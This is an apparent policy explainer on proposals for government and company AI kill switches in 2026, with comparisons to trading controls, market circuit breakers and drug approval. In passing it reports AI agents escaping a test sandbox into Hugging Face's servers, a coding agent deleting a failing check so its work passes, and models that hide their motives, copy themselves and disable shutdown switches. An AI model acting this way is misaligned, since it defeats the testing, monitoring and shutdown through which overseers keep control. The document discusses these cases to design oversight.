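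The shutdown was also an easy case because Anthropic obeyed the order, the weights were private, and the models were doing ordinary work for customers. Closing customer accounts is much simpler than catching an agent that has got into other people's computers. The letter also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from running the models internally, so it would have done little about an accident like the one at Hugging Face a month later.

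Most of the disruption came from the way the government wrote the order. Officials were worried about a weakness in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, but the letter restricted users by nationality. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the model but not a British hospital. Harvard Law Review found the legal basis odd too, because the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreigners.

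The word "export" caused further confusion. A ban on exporting the weights would barely have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave the servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic read the order as covering any use of the running models. Commerce may have intended that, but it is doubtful that export law reaches that far.

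The government could have issued a more precise order, naming the behaviour it wanted blocked and setting a deadline, with suspension to follow if Anthropic missed it. Sacks would say that officials tried something like this when they asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak. But by Anthropic's account, the instruction came by phone with 90 minutes' notice and no details, which gave engineers little to work on. The government eventually accepted a narrower filter for Fable 5 and a list of approved organizations for Mythos 5. If it had ordered similar measures first, far more people would have kept access to a working model.

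The broad order may also have made future stops less effective. Several suppliers advertised alternatives to American models afterwards, and even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. A customer that follows this advice is safer from a sudden government order, but the developer cannot switch off its copy in an emergency. It is unclear how many customers have switched. International Business Times reports that fears of new restrictions eased after Fable's return, and that price and performance now matter more to business customers.

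## Who should be able to order a stop, and on what evidence?

In June 2026, a poorly targeted export order led Anthropic to take two frontier models offline for everyone. Within days, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein pointed out that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. In October, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) found it still unclear who would pull a kill switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it.

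In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, according to Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But four recent proposals each give the decision to order a shutdown to someone different.

| Proposal | Who decides | What would justify a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
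|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Whatever the company considers an emergency | Senator Paul blocked it in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | A listed kind of incident has already happened | Before the House since July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
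| California expert panel | State officials | A company has refused to contain a dangerous system | Recommendations to lawmakers |

### The company decides

According to Anews, Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Of the four, this is the closest to the emergency-stop half of a minimal rule, because it gives no new power to anyone outside the company. Kennedy's worst case is a model that keeps improving itself until people can no longer control it. Paul feared that such an open-ended requirement could apply even to search engines.

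Kennedy had not expected much help from other Republicans. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he told Fox News in a story carried by WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Warner thought the problem was Congress as a whole, which he said never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

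There are good reasons to leave the decision with the company. Its engineers will usually see the trouble first, and they know which customers a shutdown would hurt. They can also act within minutes on a suspicion too weak to satisfy a court.

But a company that stops its own model loses sales at once, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the model keeps running. The company may also not know that anything is wrong. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). These failures suggest that noticing an emergency can be harder than stopping it, and noticing would be harder still for an official outside the company. They don't show that anyone refused to order a stop.

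### A federal official decides

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

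The definition also includes companies that build someone else's model into their own product, if they earn enough from it. It excludes developers that keep their models entirely to themselves, however capable those models are. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

These figures could change, because the secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. Each update would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's relevance to national security and how its developer distributes the weights. A future secretary could therefore widen or narrow the law considerably without going back to Congress.

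The secretary would also issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from producing answers or actions.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as a risk.
4. Shut the model down.

In writing that rule, the secretary must consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The rule is due within 90 days, but the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies might have to build the switch before they see those standards.

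The bill does not require testing. It mentions testing only to define red-teaming and to exclude incidents that happen during tests. A company could comply and still release a model that nobody had checked for dangerous abilities.

### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an order after any of these had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
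- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of lost control include a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, undermines monitoring or gets access to its own weights without permission.

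Only the trigger for unintended conduct requires anyone to have suffered harm. The loss-of-control trigger is especially broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing software check so that its work appears to pass has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and a large developer might see such behavior every day. Read literally, the bill could give the secretary grounds for some kind of order against almost any covered company at almost any time.

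The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. For the coding agent, a proportionate order might restrict one feature. A worldwide shutdown would be hard to defend, but the company would have to obey it while contesting it.

The bill is surprisingly narrow in one respect, because an order requires that an incident "has occurred". If testers discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the secretary could not issue an order until something went wrong. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses similar language in the part about what companies must be able to do, but not in the clause on emergency orders.

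Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face incident and the June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it fits the June dispute poorly. In June, officials were worried about a weakness in a safeguard, and the bill's triggers do not include a weakness not yet exploited.

### How a company could challenge the order

The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.

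The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request doesn't pause the order. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that files at the last moment could wait until a week after the order for an outcome. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. The court might suspend the order while it considers the case, but the company can't count on that.

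A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The fine alone would not make a complete shutdown the cheaper choice for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Such a company takes in about $137 million a day, so shutting down would cost it nearly seven times the maximum fine in lost sales. The attorney general could also sue, and a company that defied an emergency order might lose customers.

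### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, an event that would otherwise trigger the emergency power would apparently not trigger it if it happened during such testing.

On the other hand, the red-teaming exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled at that point. Hugging Face had also not agreed to take part in a test.

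But "other structured testing" is undefined and doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could say that its agents were still working through a planned set of tasks, which is structured testing by any ordinary meaning. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion, so a company could rely on it twice. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were pursuing the intended goal of solving the test, but by a method nobody intended. Thierer describes the incident in roughly those terms, as a system doing what it was told. A court could decide either way, but the literal wording favours the company.

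Anthropic's policy framework from June has better wording. It would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" (Anthropic, 2026). Applied to escapes, this exception would cover a model that broke out of a sandbox built to test whether it could, but not OpenAI's agents, because their test was supposed to measure hacking skill inside the sandbox.

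Even with better wording, the order would have come too late. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If those 15 days had started with OpenAI's security alert on July 19, the report would have been due on August 3, about three weeks after the break-in ended.

### A judge decides

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before a stop. Politico revealed the draft on October 16, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

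1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically review a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department may ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model.
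4. The judge decides. No other federal department or official may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

No AI incident disclosed so far has done that much damage, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The power could still be useful, because the draft bases it on future risk rather than past damage. The draft would allow an order to stop a model that was about to help someone make a biological weapon, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not. But only the AI Kill Switch Act would apply if an agent disabled a safety restriction at a power station without putting many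 lives at risk.

Critics objected most strongly to the burden of proof. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its finding. The judge would also have to consider the harm a stop would do to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who argued that passing the draft would leave people "less protected against catastrophic risks than we are under existing law".

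Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a substantial power, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared it to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case, and that courts need to act at least that fast on AI. The two sides may be closer than they sound. They agree that a judge should be involved, but disagree about whether the model keeps running while the case is decided.

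As a compromise, Anthropic's June framework suggests letting an agency impose a temporary remedy in an imminent catastrophe. The remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

A judge would also need evidence, which under the draft would come mainly from an evaluator working for the developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but was surprised that it did not require evaluators to hold a government licence. He expects that without this requirement they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

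### State officials decide

In November, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Its four members included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI. The panel also wanted large developers to show that they can shut a model down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

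Waiting for a refusal has the advantage of giving the company the first chance to act, with officials stepping in only if it won't. A law would still have to define a refusal, because a company might offer a partial fix that officials consider inadequate. Anthropic and the White House had roughly this argument in June.

A state would also struggle to confine its order to its own territory. Blocking Californian users would not stop an agent from attacking a hospital in Ohio, so an effective California order would have to stop the model everywhere. Other states might object to losing it, and the federal government might be relying on it. If several states had the same power, one could demand that a company shut its model down while another demanded that it keep a public service running.

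Newsom answers that Washington has left a vacuum, and Congress has indeed passed no frontier safety law. He is widely expected to run for president, so he has a political interest in contrasting himself with Washington. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

States can already ask a court to stop a company. In October, eight states suing OpenAI wanted a judge to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. Calvin warned that Anthropic's draft could prevent states from enforcing such orders. Cimino has since promised to preserve a state role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model, according to thezvi. That role would let states check that a company can shut down a model, which is much less power than being able to order a shutdown.

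### How sure should the decision-maker be?

A stop can be worthwhile even when the disaster it guards against probably won't happen. Suppose a three-day stop would cost the developer and its customers $450 million, and would avert $10 billion of harm if the danger turned out to be real. These numbers are invented. The stop pays when the chance of the harm, *p*, satisfies:

*p* × $10 billion > $450 million, so *p* > 4.5%.

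If the stop has only a 50% chance of working, perhaps because the agent has already copied its tools to other machines, it averts $5 billion in losses on average and is worth its cost only when *p* exceeds 9%.

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not. A judge who applied that test to the disaster itself would refuse to order a stop when the chance of disaster was 40%, even though the expected harm would be $4 billion, nearly nine times the cost of stopping. A well-drafted law would require solid evidence of a serious chance of disaster, without requiring that the disaster be likely.

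The same example shows why it matters who decides. Suppose the company bears $300 million of the cost of a stop, but would pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion if the harm occurred, because bankruptcy or the difficulty of proving fault would protect it from the rest. If the stop is certain to work, the company does better by stopping only when the chance of harm exceeds 15%. Between 4.5% and 15%, it would keep the model running even though society would be better off if it stopped.

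An official, by contrast, may be too quick to order a stop. If voters would blame the official for a disaster but not for lost sales, almost any risk could look like a reason to stop. An official who wanted to hurt the company might order a stop regardless of the risk.

Delay can also change whether a stop is worthwhile. At a 6% chance of harm, an immediate stop that works averts $600 million in harm on average, for a net gain of $150 million. A hearing would protect the company from a mistaken order, but if the two-day wait cuts the chance of success to 50%, the stop averts only $300 million on average, which is less than it costs.

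About 21 of every 22 stops ordered at the 4.5% break-even point would prove unnecessary. Few officials could keep their jobs with that record, which is a good argument for partial stops. If restricting only the dangerous function costs $45 million and works half the time, it is worth doing at any chance above 0.9%. The decision-maker can then act on weaker evidence and do less damage when that evidence proves wrong.

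### The fear of political misuse

Thierer thinks a government kill switch is dangerous no matter what evidence is required to use it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he raises First Amendment free speech concerns and calls a mandated switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". An official who can switch off a chatbot can interrupt people who are using it to find information or write.

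Congress faced the same objection in 2010 over a proposed "internet kill switch" for severe cyber or national-security emergencies. Its backers abandoned it, partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower, since it would not apply to the internet or to smaller AI companies. But one of the four abilities it would require of a company is to suspend an individual user whom the secretary has identified as likely to break the company's terms of service. That should worry anyone who shares Thierer's concern, because those terms can prohibit legal speech.

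The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easier to imagine how the power to order a stop could be misused. In negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received that label. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*. An email reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* is awkward for the government. A senior Pentagon official sent it to Amodei hours before the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

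The dispute shows that officials can use a security power against a company during a quarrel about contract terms. Lin's order does not prove abuse, because it was only preliminary.

The case also shows that courts can be slow to help. Raul, a lawyer who had signed a brief supporting the company, writes in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) that Hegseth made the designation on March 4 and the hearing before Lin took place on March 24. That wait was longer than the June suspension. If a court took as long to review a shutdown order, the damage would be done before the judge ruled.

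Refusing to create a new power would not remove this danger, because officials could still use export law. Anthropic's draft might not remove it either. The draft would forbid other agencies to suspend a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. The June letter imposed a licence requirement, not a suspension, so a similar letter might fall outside the ban.

Party politics complicates the choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. Many of them want stronger AI rules, but any federal power they created in the new Congress would go first to Trump's officials. Bullock says of Anthropic's draft that even someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it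 responsibly.

### The fear of acting too late

A company or a court could also take too long to order a stop. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. If a model is doing any of these things, the delay may make the stop less effective.

Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the bill to resolve a cyber intrusion as it happens, and the timing at Hugging Face supports him. When an agent is breaking into a network, the company's own staff are probably the only people who can act in time. A federal order makes more sense for a lasting danger, such as a company that keeps selling a model after it has caused serious harm.

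Different safeguards therefore deal with different fears.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Fear it answers | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must keep a working switch | Kennedy's and Lieu's bills | Acting too late | The company may not notice the danger or may not want to stop |
| The order takes effect before any appeal | AI Kill Switch Act | Acting too late | A wrongful order does its damage first |
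| Companies report incidents within 48 hours | California panel | Acting too late | The clock starts only after the company knows |
| A temporary order ends unless a court upholds it | Anthropic's June framework | Political misuse | The judge must understand technical evidence quickly |
| Officials treat equally capable models alike | Anthropic's June framework | Political misuse | The company needs access to a fast court to enforce it |
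| The government assigns the evaluators | California panel; an option in Anthropic's framework | Acting too late, if company-chosen evaluators would go easy | Officials could choose evaluators who share their views |

The most promising combination is an official order that takes effect at once and expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it. In the example, each day offline costs $150 million, so an order issued out of spite could do $450 million of damage if it expired after three days, and $2.85 billion if it lasted 19 days, as the June suspension nearly did. An official could still issue a bad order, but the time limit would make it much less useful for doing deliberate harm.

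A short limit could also encourage officials to act sooner in a real emergency, since they would need only enough evidence for a brief stop and could collect more while the model was offline. The law would have to prevent them from renewing the order every three days on the same evidence. It would also have to give the judge someone to consult besides the company and the official who wants the model shut down.

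## What happened in other industries that require tests or a stop?

Automated stock trading is the closest precedent for a minimal AI rule. Trading firms in the European Union must test their software before using it and be able to cancel all their orders at once. American brokers must block orders that break preset limits. Neither the EU nor the United States requires firms to get a regulator's permission for each new program.

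### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software mistake cost Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described the cause in a 2013 settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on.

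The old program split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted those shares and had not retested the program. The program kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a $3.15 billion bet against others.

Knight could have caught the fault earlier. Its systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and those began to fail too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

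The error cost Knight Capital about $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The full loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight's trades also made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got much worse prices than they should have.

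### A rule that was already in force

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. This "naked" access accounted for 38% of US share trading, according to a figure quoted in the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2014). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule or Rule 15c3-5, ended the practice. A broker must now do the following:

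1. Set limits in advance on how much each customer, and the firm itself, can put at risk.
2. Check every order against those limits automatically, before it reaches the exchange.
3. Block orders that look mistaken or duplicated.
4. Review the controls every year and have the chief executive certify them.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending system itself failed. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend drill, and had fixed only that fault. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

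The Knight case is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that the SEC had never explained why brokers needed a rule when they already stood to lose so much from a bad trade. Knight stood to lose almost everything, but neither that risk nor the legal duty got it to have a second technician check the installation. The fine was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost.

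Compliance is still patchy. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of recent inspections by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, left some types of order out of their checks, or relied on a supplier's tools without understanding them. An AI developer could comply just as poorly with a testing law by running standard tests that don't suit its model.

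### What the American rule cost

GAO's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the SEC expected the rule to cost brokers a total of $114.4 million at first and $112.9 million a year afterwards. The annual cost averages about $82,000 for each of 1,375 brokers. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) implies about $92,000 each for 500 brokers. Both figures are estimates, not measurements, and both include $20,500 per firm for hardware and software, so the SEC seems to have carried its original guess forward for 15 years.

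The effect on trading is better documented. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, examined what happened when the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The new checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but shares became easier to trade and the cost of trading fell.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at $10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $10.05. A very fast trader can buy the share before the firm updates its price. The firm expects to lose money this way, so it charges everyone slightly more. If a safety check delays the fast trader by a fraction of a second, the firm can update its price in time and charge less. The study found that investors received all of this saving.

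The SEC had expected the checks to make trading harder, as the Mercatus Center noted when it criticized the agency for not estimating the cost. That forecast was too pessimistic, which should make people a little less confident in forecasts that an AI rule will do serious damage. But much of the speed that the rule removed had only moved money from one trader to another. A better AI model gives its users something new, and a delay would keep them from having it sooner.

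The study did not measure whether the rule prevented accidents or discouraged new trading methods. Some traders expected it to discourage them. Adam Afshar, who ran an AI-based investment firm, told a conference that brokers would trade fast while their customers traded slowly, according to Markets Media.

### Europe's tests and kill switch

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which began to apply in January 2018, is much closer to a minimal AI rule. Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm, or substantially changes an old one, it must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or add to disorder in the market. It must run these tests on systems separate from those it trades on. The firm then sets limits on the number and value of orders the algorithm may send, and someone chosen by senior management approves the launch. Once a year, the firm must check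 that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The regulation also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop a single faulty program and leave the rest running. AI developers would need similar records to shut down one dangerous agent without cutting off every customer.

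Automated trading continued to thrive under these rules. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, collected figures from 52 trading venues and found that high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, stayed at around 60% of share volume through 2018 and 2019 (ESMA, 2021). Algorithms did almost no bond trading until mid-2019, but they accounted for about 80% of it by the third quarter. ESMA proposed no major changes, and most respondents to its consultation liked the framework.

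This is good evidence that testing and a kill switch can coexist with a fast-moving industry, but it doesn't show that the rules had no drawbacks. The figures begin in the year the rules took effect, so they can't be compared with an earlier period. Firms that had given up on algorithmic trading because of the rules were also less likely to answer the consultation. Trading volume is a poor measure of innovation, since a firm can trade a lot with old methods.

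The rules did not end accidents. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. British regulators later found that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The controls and the cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the order, but the $1.4 billion in sales still disrupted several markets, and Nordic share prices plunged for a few minutes.

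ESMA responded by reviewing firms' controls in 2024, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. ESMA (2026) then issued guidance because national regulators were supervising testing and order limits differently. Britain kept the EU rules after leaving, and its regulator found that most of the trading firms it sampled understood their duties but varied widely in how well they met them, according to CMS's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

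### What an AI law could borrow from trading rules

The most useful idea is the automatic limit. A broker can notice that a program has spent 1,000 times its allowance without understanding why it is misbehaving. An AI developer could similarly set limits on how many outside systems an agent may contact or how long it may run unattended, and have software cut off any agent that exceeds them. A limit of zero outside connections, enforced by software the agents could not change, might have stopped OpenAI's agents in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face.

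Many AI dangers would not trip a limit like that. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, its output is a few pages of text that look much like homework help. Brokers know what a bad order looks like, but there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

Trading mistakes are also unusually easy to repair. A kill switch can't reverse a completed trade, but an exchange sometimes can. After the Knight accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, and Knight found new investors within a week. Money can compensate most victims of a bad trade, but not people killed in an epidemic, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible. Trading therefore offers encouraging evidence about the burden of a minimal rule, but weaker evidence about how much protection it would give.

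### When the whole market stops

Exchanges can also halt trading across the whole market. American regulators introduced these halts after the crash of October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. The halts now depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. China introduced similar halts in January 2016, using an index of 300 large companies.

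| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 7% fall: 15 minutes | 5% move: 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 13% fall: 15 minutes | None |
| Market closes for the day | 20% fall | 7% move |

In the United States, the two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4 p.m. anyway.

The American halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Each time, the index fell 7%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and after it resumed the index did not fall as far as 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the system had worked as intended and that its thresholds needed no change. The halts were meant to give people time to check their positions and find buyers. Prices could still fall afterward, and on March 16 the index finished about 12% down.

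China's system lasted four trading days. On January 4, its first day in use, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On January 7 the same thing happened so quickly that the whole session, including the 15-minute halt, lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that evening, saying it had done more harm than good.

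The usual explanation is a "magnet effect". An investor who expects the market to close for the day after a 7% fall has a strong reason to sell when it is down 5% or 6%, and that selling pushes the market towards the closure. China's thresholds made this worse because only two percentage points separated the first halt from the closure, compared with 13 in the United States. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper by Hui Chen and three other economists, shows how a halt can raise volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire.

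An AI shutdown rule could also create a magnet effect. If customers knew that a certain kind of incident would take a model offline for weeks, they might rush to finish their work on it at the first rumour, just when the developer wanted less activity. A developer might also avoid looking for evidence that would trigger a shutdown order. Drafters could reduce both problems by copying the American design, which has a mild first step, a large gap before the severe one, and a fixed length announced in advance. Anthropic's customers had none of these when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

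This comparison has limits too. Stock markets close every night, so their users already know how to manage without them for a few hours, while a hospital that relies on a model around the clock may have no such practice. A trading halt works because it gives people time to think, but a runaway agent with copies elsewhere could use the same 15 minutes to spread.

### Medicines and the cost of asking permission

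Drug regulation is the best-studied example of prior approval, but a 1938 law was closer to a minimal rule. It required a company to test a new drug for safety and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. A company now had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and prove that its drug was effective as well as safe.

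The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism of this change in 1973. The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman estimated from the earlier pattern how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to the law. He calculated that it cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have, because they lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

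Some economists disputed how Peltzman calculated patients' losses. The FDA's defenders argued that the drugs that disappeared were mostly minor variations on existing ones. The number of new drugs had also started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a voluntary safety review for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that something other than American law caused a large part of the decline, but that the law still roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

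Peltzman probably understated the benefits. When the FDA reviewed medicines approved under the old law, it found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products did not work for their claimed purposes.

Even if Peltzman was right, his finding is much stronger evidence against prior approval than against a duty to test. Drug companies launched 40 new medicines a year when the law already required safety tests. That number fell after Congress also required proof of effectiveness and made companies wait for approval. An AI law that allowed release after a fixed period, unless the government objected, would resemble the 1938 system. It would still be stricter than a minimal rule that lets the developer decide whether to release.

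How long companies waited also depended on the FDA's budget. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug makers fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. They also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had barely changed, at 3.1% before the fees and 3.5% after. Much of the old delay had therefore been time spent waiting for a reviewer, so giving CAISI more staff could speed up AI testing too.

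Deadlines may also have caused problems. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data.

Fourteen months would still be too slow for AI. A developer that releases a model every four months would have three newer ones waiting before it received a decision on the first. Drug makers can bear the wait because a medicine stays the same for decades and a patent keeps rivals away for years. That stability also makes drug trials more informative than AI tests, since patients take the same pill that researchers tested. An AI developer can change a model every week, and customers can connect it to tools that testers never saw. However, an AI accident can hurt people who never used the model, whereas a drug mainly harms the people who take it.

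### Did safety rules give the drone industry to China?

Reason argues that the United States lacks a commercial drone industry because it required years of approvals and paperwork, while China, which was more permissive, came to dominate the market. Thierer says in the same article that drones can deliver blood to people in parts of Africa, but that this is illegal in America.

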